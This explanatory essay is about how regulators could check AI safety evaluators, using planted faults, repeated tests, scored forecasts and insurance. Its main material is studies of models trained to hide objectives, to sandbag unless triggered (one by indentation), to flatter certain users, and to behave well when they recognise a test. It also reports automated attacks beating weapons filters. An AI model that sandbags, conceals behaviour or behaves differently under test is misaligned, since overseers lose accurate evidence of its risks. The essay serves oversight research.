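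## Can planted faults and repeated tests reveal a lenient evaluator?

A regulator can check the accuracy of an evaluator's reports without waiting for an incident. It can plant a fault in an AI system and see whether the evaluator finds it, or have someone independent repeat part of the assessment. Both methods give the regulator results to compare the reports with. Griffin and Tang made a similar comparison between a rating agency's grades and the results of the agency's own model, but that model could also have been wrong. A planted fault is a more reliable check because whoever planted it knows it is there.

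### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

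Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
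- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew the percentage, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' got about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter got $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise readings at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

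Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers. The engineers found that only 41% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, while the engineers found readings in that range for only 19%. The auditors had apparently chosen figures that were legal but not low enough to attract attention. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

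The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut theirs.

A lack of skill cannot explain the false reports. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. Many auditors had probably skipped some readings, since a full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost around $800 to carry out, far more than the usual price of an audit.

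Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat readings.

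### What an AI regulator could copy

Random assignment would stop a developer from hiring whichever evaluator it expects to give the lowest estimate. In the earlier example of five honest evaluators, the developer would then get the lowest estimate only one time in five. A levy on developers could finance a central fund to pay evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who funds them and how to protect their independence.

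Retesting could strongly deter evaluators from understating their findings. Suppose an evaluator understates ten findings in its reports over a year, and a regulator has somebody else retest a random 20% of all findings. If a retest always exposes an understatement, the evaluator has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of going undetected that year. If a retest exposes it only half the time, the chance is 35% (0.9¹⁰). If only a catastrophe could expose the evaluator, and the yearly risk of one were 2%, the chance would be 98%.

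AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution tests because a developer can store an exact copy of a model, with its safeguards, and give it to a second evaluator months later, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the results are harder to compare. Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants, so a large gap between their readings was hard to explain away. Two AI evaluators may use different tests and disagree without either being lenient. A regulator would therefore have to decide in advance how somebody could repeat each kind of finding and how large a difference would suggest leniency.

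There are also far fewer developers than factories, so a regulator that randomised by company could not expect a clear result. It could still choose at random which findings to retest, since one assessment may contain dozens.

A similar system for AI would share one weakness of the Gujarat system. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance and could run more cleanly that day. An AI developer also knows when an evaluator is testing its model, and could turn on a safeguard just for the test. A second evaluator could avoid this for products open to the public by testing them through ordinary customer accounts. For internal systems, it would need records of which safeguards were running on other days.

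Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need to, because pollution varies enough by itself. Serious faults in AI systems are rare, so a regulator that wants to see how an evaluator handles them may have to create some.

### Searching for a planted fault

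Researchers have run several such searches on language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early one, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the scoring used to train it, and the researchers trained it to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then examined the model with a range of auditing tools, and three discovered the objective.

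Four teams are too few to establish a success rate. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99%. The teams also had no models without a planted fault to examine, so the exercise could not measure how often they would report a fault in such a model. That rate matters because an evaluator that reports faults in every model would also catch every planted one.

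*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models that were not sandbagging, and the searchers did much worse. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One group of researchers prepared five models. Two performed badly unless their input contained a secret trigger, and their much better performance with the trigger showed that they had the ability. The other three were not sandbagging, though two of them behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious.

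A second group, of three or four people, had to identify the sandbaggers. It first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models on examples of good answers. The table gives the group's stated probability, after each phase, that each model was sandbagging.

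| Model | What it really was | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; a weak model disguised as a larger one | 95% | 95% |

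After the first phase, the group was right about only one of the five models. It was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release, although Cedar was a sandbagger, and it suspected all three innocent models. After the second phase, it was right about two. It had identified Cedar as a sandbagger and become less suspicious of Maple, but had lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak.

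The group ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train Oak on a hacking task. Later analysis suggested that it would probably have got both right if it had done this training. An evaluator's score therefore depends on time and access as well as skill, so a regulator should not call an evaluator lenient for missing a fault that the developer's restrictions prevented it from finding.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured success rates on a larger scale. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, in four different ways, producing 56 models. An AI agent acted as the evaluator and made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as a success. Even under this generous rule, it succeeded in only 35.5% of attempts when limited to conversing with the model.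 The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all tools, it was 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had only light training in concealment. It was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training in concealment. An evaluator that scored 51% on the first set and one that scored 22% on the second might therefore be equally good. A fair comparison needs the same faults, or faults drawn at random from the same collection.

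Such a comparison needs few faults. If a regulator plants 20 unrelated faults and requires an evaluator to find at least 16, an evaluator that normally finds 90% of such faults will pass about 96% of the time, and one that normally finds 60% will pass about 5% of the time. Waiting for catastrophes would take hundreds or thousands of system-years to distinguish strict evaluators from lenient ones. But an evaluator that finds all 20 planted faults could still miss up to 14% of similar faults, at 95% confidence, and that limit does not apply to dissimilar ones.

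### Missing a fault and failing to report it

A low score on planted faults shows that an evaluator's reports are incomplete, but not why. In the following invented example, three evaluators each assess systems containing 20 planted faults. Before writing their reports, they must deposit their raw test results and working notes with the regulator.

| Number of faults | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
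|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Visible in the raw results | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Recognised in the working notes | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| Mentioned in the report | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A reader of the reports would think the three evaluators equally good. Evaluator A's tests failed to bring out half of the faults, so A needs better tests or more access. Evaluator B had the evidence for 18 faults but misread half of it. The AI agent in the AuditBench study made the same kind of mistake as B. One planted behaviour was a tone that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The agent had summaries that described exactly this, but mistook it for flattery.

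Evaluator C's staff recognised 17 faults and left eight out of the report. They may have thought those eight too minor to mention, so the regulator should define beforehand which faults are serious enough to require reporting. If the eight were serious by that definition, C concealed them.

An evaluator that intends to conceal faults may also keep them out of its notes. The regulator can then observe the same evaluator under two arrangements, as the Gujarat researchers did. It could plant 40 faults, randomly assigning half to assessments the developer pays for and half to assessments a central fund pays for, and compare the reports. Suppose the evaluator reports 17 of 20 faults when the fund pays and 9 of 20 when the developer pays. If the source of payment made no difference, a shortfall at least this large in the developer-paid reports would happen only about 1% of the time.

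The chance that a fault appears in a report is the chance that the evaluator finds it multiplied by the chance that the evaluator reports a fault it has found. The evaluator reports 85% of all faults when the fund pays and 45% when the developer pays. If it reports everything it finds when the fund pays, and searches equally hard in both cases, then it reports only 45/85, or about 53%, of the faults it finds when the developer pays.

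The evaluator may not search equally hard, however. Auditors in Gujarat seem to have saved money by not taking readings, and an AI evaluator could likewise skip the tests most likely to reveal problems. The developer's servers normally record every message sent to a model, so if the evaluator concealed a result, the records will include the test that produced it. If it avoided the result instead, they will show fewer or easier tests.

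### When a second test succeeds

The clearest recent example of an independent test concerns hacking. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities if it can find and develop previously unknown attacks of every severity on many well-protected, real critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the threshold. In November, it released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a "Critical" rating.

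The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong security controls, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. The next table compares the results with those the institute reported in April from a test on a small, weakly defended network.

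| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The results are mainly evidence about the second way of meeting it, because a test on one simulated network cannot show what a model would do against many real systems.

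These successes refute any claim that the models could not break into a hardened network unaided. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. But a success refutes only claims about the conditions tested. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse. These results would therefore not refute a claim that the public version cannot defeat an alert security team.

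OpenAI's rating was severe, so the institute's tests checked whether the company had exaggerated. The same tests would have exposed a developer or evaluator that had rated these models too leniently.

The institute was only partly independent of OpenAI. It designed the network itself, so OpenAI could not have trained its models on the answers. But it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with safeguards disabled. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 using both its own tests and results published by the model's developer, Z.ai. When both organizations have measured the same ability, readers can check whether the developer's results are consistently more favorable. Readers can similarly compare the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports with METR's reviews of them.

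### When a second test fails

Failures are much harder to interpret. Mythos Preview was the first model to break all the way through the institute's weaker network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail in a single attempt and a 34% chance of seeing it fail in all of three attempts. The evaluator would need nine attempts to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 5%.

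Time limits can also make a capable model appear to fail. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours or more, so an evaluator with a 40-hour limit would have recorded at least half of them as failures. A report that a model could not do something should therefore state the number of attempts and the time and money allowed for each.

The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra earlier on different challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on the easy ones, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, but the model solved none at the top level, called Elite. This does not contradict the later results, since the challenges were different and Irregular had already found a sharp increase in ability. But a reader would have been wrong to conclude from the Elite failures that the model could not break into a well-protected network.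 The institute had also misjudged the difficulty. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

Partial progress can give some warning. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps needed to break through the weaker network completely, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An evaluator that reports only "failed" would give the same verdict to a model that completed 30 steps as to one that completed two.

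Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry, but the attacker takes the place of the model. Anthropic runs bug bounties that pay outsiders who find ways past its biological-weapons filters. This reverses the issuer-pays incentive, because the outsiders earn money only when they find a flaw. Between April and September 2026, they worked on eight questions that the filters should have blocked.

Anthropic then ran an automated attack system on 24 pairings of the same questions with three generations of the filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

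The 24 pairings are not independent, since the same questions recur and the filters are related. But even if each question counts only once, the system beat the best human on all eight, which would happen about 0.4% of the time if the two were equally likely to win. An evaluator that had judged the filters by the bounties alone would probably have overestimated them. The comparison does not show how strong the filters are against the next method. Anthropic also made the comparison itself and has not yet published the details outsiders need to judge it, though it plans to.

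A second check that finds nothing new may miss the same problems as the first. Anthropic used to review a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The review found nothing that existing checks had not already caught, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent rerun had the same result. The existing checks may be thorough, or the review may be unable to recognise the problems they miss. Planting a few bad examples in the sample would help to show which explanation is right.

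### Artificial faults and natural ones

A high score on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arise naturally. They created each behaviour with narrow, deliberate training, which tends to leave a concentrated trace inside the model, whereas a natural problem may be spread more thinly. If an evaluator finds 90% of planted faults but is half as likely to find natural ones, it finds only 45% of those.

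Artificial cases can also contain giveaways. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) examined a public collection of 176 staged attacks by AI agents and 400 honest runs. When each attack was paired with each honest run, the attack had the shorter average command in about 91% of pairs. A monitor could therefore have scored well just by flagging runs with short commands. The researchers do not conclude that monitors relied on this cue, and they found that one monitor's scores remained informative among runs with commands of similar length.

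But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. In Taylor and colleagues' study, people trying to defeat the searchers made the sandbagging models by training them directly to imitate a weaker model. A model that began to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its written reasoning.

A developer can get around this problem by reusing faults that arose naturally. When it fixes one, it can keep the old version and later give it to an evaluator that has not heard about the fault. Anthropic could have done this with the missing filter on its feedback platforms before announcing the gap. To test the evaluator without exposing anyone to danger, the developer could set the filter to block a harmless phrase, remove the filter from one platform, and see whether the evaluator notices that the phrase gets through there. Old faults are still an imperfect sample because they include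 only the ones that somebody found.

### Models that recognise tests

Both methods are less reliable when a model behaves differently under testing. The cue can be as small as a change in indentation. Oak, the sandbagger that the searchers first identified and then doubted, did badly on hacking tasks when its tool description was indented by the usual four spaces, and well when it was indented by two. Anyone who tested it in the normal format would have seen a weak model every time.

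Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, so the evaluator will understate the problem tenfold. There is a 61% chance that 100 tests will reveal no misbehaviour, compared with 0.6% if the model recognised none of them. A second evaluator with similar tests would have the same difficulty.

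Planted faults can at least show whether an evaluator would notice such a model. In one of the AuditBench behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to people who seemed to be Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The AI agent rarely discovered this through conversation, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it had the most suitable tool and the models had the lighter training in concealment. If an evaluator can't find this behaviour when it has been planted, it has no basis for ruling out that the behaviour has arisen naturally in another model.

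### Evaluators with the same blind spot

A repeated assessment can reveal an error only if the second evaluator does not make the same one. If two evaluators each miss 30% of serious faults and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for two bonds defaulting together gives 19.5%. Evaluators who trained at the same few organisations, read the same papers and use the same AI models to run their tests could easily have a correlation that high.

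Planted faults can reveal a blind spot that evaluators share, because whoever planted the faults already knows what the evaluators should find. In the AuditBench study, an agent that could only converse with the models found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from an automated testing program called Petri, it found the first behaviour in 37 attempts and the second in 41. Neither method was better for both behaviours, so a regulator would learn more from one evaluator of each type than from two of the same type. Planted faults test only for the kinds of fault that somebody thinks of planting. If the regulator's experts share the evaluators' assumptions, they will plant the faults that the evaluators already look for.

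### Evaluators who know that someone is checking

People also behave differently when they expect a test. In Gujarat, auditors at factories under the old system at first had no reason to think anyone would check their readings. When engineers began checking them at the end of the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at these factories started to report more accurately there. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that the risk of a check improves reporting on its own.

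Checking an evaluator changes its behaviour. This benefits the public, because the purpose of checking is to get accurate reports, but it makes it harder to measure how lenient the evaluator used to be. A regulator that wants a fair estimate of past leniency should retest old findings on stored copies of the models before it announces that checks have begun.

After that, the regulator can announce how often it will check, as long as the evaluator cannot tell which cases it has chosen. An evaluator that recognises planted faults can search hard for those and remain lenient about everything else. The people who plant the faults should work for neither the developer nor the evaluator, because a developer that wants to keep its evaluator could warn it. The regulator can also compare the evaluator's effort on systems with and without planted faults. If the evaluator consistently spends 60 hours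 on systems with planted faults and 20 on those without, and the difference appears even before it finds anything, it has probably learned to tell them apart.

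## Could scored forecasts or insurance losses supply the missing record?

An evaluator that rates a system's catastrophic risk as "very low" also has expectations about more ordinary events. It may expect that no one will get past the system's filters for a year, or that the developer's next model will fail at a certain kind of cyberattack. If it published these expectations beside its verdict, each with a probability and a date, anyone could check them against what had happened by then.

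### Scoring five predictions

A common way to check them is the Brier score. For each prediction, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, two evaluators assess the same system and register probabilities for the same five events.

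| Event within a year of the assessment | A | B | Happened? | A's square | B's square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider publishes a way past the weapons filters | 70% | 20% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| The developer's next model breaks into a test network that defeated this one | 60% | 30% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The developer reports a critical safety incident | 40% | 10% | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |
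| Reviewers miss more than 10% of planted harmful conversations | 50% | 10% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Somebody steals the model | 5% | 1% | No | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.13** | **0.39** |

Evaluator B scored worse than someone who always answers 50%. B gave each of these worrying events a lower probability than A did, and three of the five happened, as we would expect if B were lenient. B may also have been unlucky. Even if B's probabilities had been exactly right, A would have scored better about 14% of the time, because A scores better whenever at least two of the first four events happen.

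If the events are independent, the five outcomes were about 22 times as probable under A's figures as under B's. In the earlier example, an evaluator with ten systems in use needed 33 years without a catastrophe before its record was 20 times as probable under a yearly risk of 0.1% per system as under one of 1%. Predictions about ordinary events distinguish the two evaluators sooner because they give those events very different probabilities, and several of the events happen.

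The Brier score also rewards honesty. An evaluator that believes the chance is p but states q adds (q − p)² to its expected score, so it does best by stating p. But the score is a poor test of claims about catastrophe, because it barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. Stating 40% for an event with a 50% chance adds 0.01 on average, while stating 0.1% for an event with a 1% chance adds only 0.00008, despite understating the risk tenfold. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes the two errors more equally, adding 0.020 and 0.014. Under either score, however, an evaluator that states 0.1% scores slightly better than one that states 1% until the catastrophe happens.

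A regulator should give every evaluator the same list of questions, because evaluators that chose their own could choose easy ones. Someone other than the evaluators should be appointed to decide what happened. A common list also lets readers compare evaluators with one another, as research on tests of forecasters recommends. The questions should be ones on which evaluators disagree. If evaluator A puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and evaluator B puts it at 0.1%, but both make the same forecast about next year's filters, they will get the same score on that forecast.

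### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

Scored predictions would be most useful if people who forecast the next year accurately were also more reliable about catastrophe. In a large study that tested something close to this, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, between June and October 2022. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

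By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

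Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
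| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these figures are scored as four yes-or-no predictions, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts get 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But the four errors count as little more than one mistake, because they all arose from AI in general improving faster than most people expected. The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

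Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. One reason was that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. An evaluator who predicted "no incident" every time could look skilled for the same reason. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a regulator might learn more from a panel of evaluators than from its best-scoring member.

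The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. If the comparison covered all 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The link between real skill and beliefs could be somewhat stronger, because 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. The result therefore makes a strong link unlikely among people like these, but doesn't rule out a weak one. Readers could not have used the short-run scores to choose between the sides, and the result doesn't show which side was right about catastrophe.

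A narrower comparison might be more useful. The experts estimated a much higher risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and the groups still disagreed after months of debate. The experts were also less wrong about AI progress. This may justify giving their view of AI risk more weight, but two groups and four related questions are weak evidence.

The next set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1.

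### Questions that no event will settle

Paying forecasters for accuracy does not work if the event would make the payment worthless. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee who estimates the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and is paid at the end of that quarter. Since a bankrupt firm will not pay, the employee earns the most by answering zero, whatever the real risk. Experts who forecast a global catastrophe have the same incentive.

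For lesser claims, a regulator does not need to settle every question. Under the Brier score, an evaluator does best by reporting the probabilities it believes, even if each answer has only some chance of being checked. An evaluator could give probabilities for 50 claims about a system, and the regulator could then pick five at random for expensive investigation. As long as the evaluator can't guess which five, it has reason to be honest about all 50. But no investigation can settle whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%.

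For such questions, researchers have proposed comparing forecasters with one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly can best predict its median by estimating the true answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for existential risks.

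Karger and colleagues tested rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters, using questions whose answers could later be checked, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy, for matching the panel, or by lottery. The median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group, where lower is better. Predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as predicting the event, though it worked slightly less well on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

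Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of better forecasters. The panel's members were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, which made their forecasts a good target. A panel on AI catastrophe would have no real outcomes on which to base prizes.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could manipulate the method. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three agree. Serious research would lead to an estimate of 500 million and a quick search to 100 million. Someone who did no work might say zero, and all three would win if they all said zero. If everyone knows that Anna always does the research, Bob and Charlie have to do it too to match her estimate, but a regulator would need to know that at least one evaluator always does the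 research.

Private information is a harder problem for AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw that convinces it the risk is 5%, but expects its rivals, who have not seen the flaw, to say 0.5%. Under reciprocal scoring, its best answer is 0.5%. Karger and colleagues suggest addressing this with large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But confidential contracts with developers would prevent this sharing, so reciprocal scoring could discourage evaluators from reporting the findings the public most needs to hear.

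### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is a related method that tries to reward informative answers instead of mere agreement. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, an answer earns more the better it helps a third party, the scorer, to predict someone else's answer:

score = ln P(other's answer, given this answer) − ln P(other's answer)

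Suppose that 20% of AI systems have a serious flaw. Two evaluators test each system separately, and each gets a warning for 80% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. Each therefore gets a warning for 24% of all systems, but when one gets a warning, the chance that the other does too is 57%. The resulting scores are as follows.

| This evaluator reports | Other reports "risky" | Other reports "safe" |
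|---|---|---|
| "Risky" | +0.86 | −0.56 |
| "Safe" | −0.56 | +0.13 |

If the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator that gets a warning can expect to score +0.24 for reporting it and −0.26 for hiding it. Honesty therefore scores better, even though nobody ever finds out which systems are flawed.

Now suppose that both evaluators skip the tests and copy the rating of the developer, who rates one system in ten as risky. Each evaluator's answer then predicts the other's perfectly. Once the scorer has learned this pattern, the copiers average 0.33 per system, compared with 0.08 for two honest testers. Even if the evaluators don't conspire, using similar tests with the same blind spot raises their scores, because their shared mistakes make each evaluator's answers more predictive of the other's.

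Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people played a simple peer-prediction game many times. They soon settled on untruthful answers that paid better, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. Repeating the game made collusion unusually easy, and the flat fee had an advantage because telling the truth took no effort. But AI evaluators could also collude easily, because they are few, know one another and meet the same questions repeatedly. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concluded that the evidence for them was still too weak to recommend their use.

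Qiu and colleagues report better results with language models. They used peer-prediction scores to retrain a deceptive model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and it recovered most of its lost truthfulness. The scores came from a model about 60 times smaller. They could measure the recovery only because the questions had known answers.

They also prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. If beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large pool whose members' beliefs are drawn independently from one population. If scorers' probabilities in the example above differ by at most a factor of two, the formula requires about 1,000 evaluators and 1,000 scorers to guarantee with 95% confidence that lying gains no more than 0.1. A smaller pool might be enough in practice,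 but the proof does not cover it. The proof also assumes that beliefs are drawn independently, which is not true of AI evaluators who trained at the same few organisations.

### Putting an insurer's money at stake

Insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to estimate risk well, even if no one scores the estimate. In an AI Frontiers essay, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of choosing and paying licensed verifiers. The insurer would then risk its own capital on its assessment.

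Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss for which it is liable. An insurer covering that liability would pay out $10 million a year on average. If the insurer estimates the chance at 0.1% and charges $1 million a year, it loses $9 million a year on average. A verifier that made the same mistake would lose at most its future fees, and only if somebody traced the loss to its report.

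Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that insurance probably won't work unless the law makes developers pay for harm, since a company that would never have to pay has little reason to buy insurance.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else will bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it, and finds that it depends on four things:

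- **The policyholder.** Insurers put more effort into a few large companies than into many small customers.
- **The risk.** Clear and strict liability leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres, and quick claims let the insurer connect a loss with the behaviour that caused it. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure.
- **The insurer.** Specialists tend to prevent losses better than general insurers. Mutuals, which their policyholders own, do especially well.
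- **The market.** An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit of its safety research.

Trout therefore favours requiring insurance only from the few most advanced developers, but for at least about $2 billion of catastrophic loss, with no exclusions for the main threats. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. A broader requirement with limits of around $100 million would achieve much less, because insurers could offer cheap cover and wait to see what claims came in. With $2 billion at stake, they could not risk waiting for claims and would have to study what could cause a disaster before one happened.

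Other industries give this argument some support. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution. The nuclear industry, however, already had a specialist insurer at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The industry's mutual insurer and its own inspection body, which Trout considers more effective, came afterwards. Trout is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

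Trout and two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, make a more optimistic case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They note that insurers promoted brick houses in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and crash tests in the twentieth century. But houses burned and cars crashed often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked.

### What claims show, and where they stop

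Frequent harms from AI could produce the same kind of evidence. If 2% of an insurer's 10,000 customers normally make a claim each year, the insurer expects about 200 claims. Chance alone would be very unlikely to raise that to 250.

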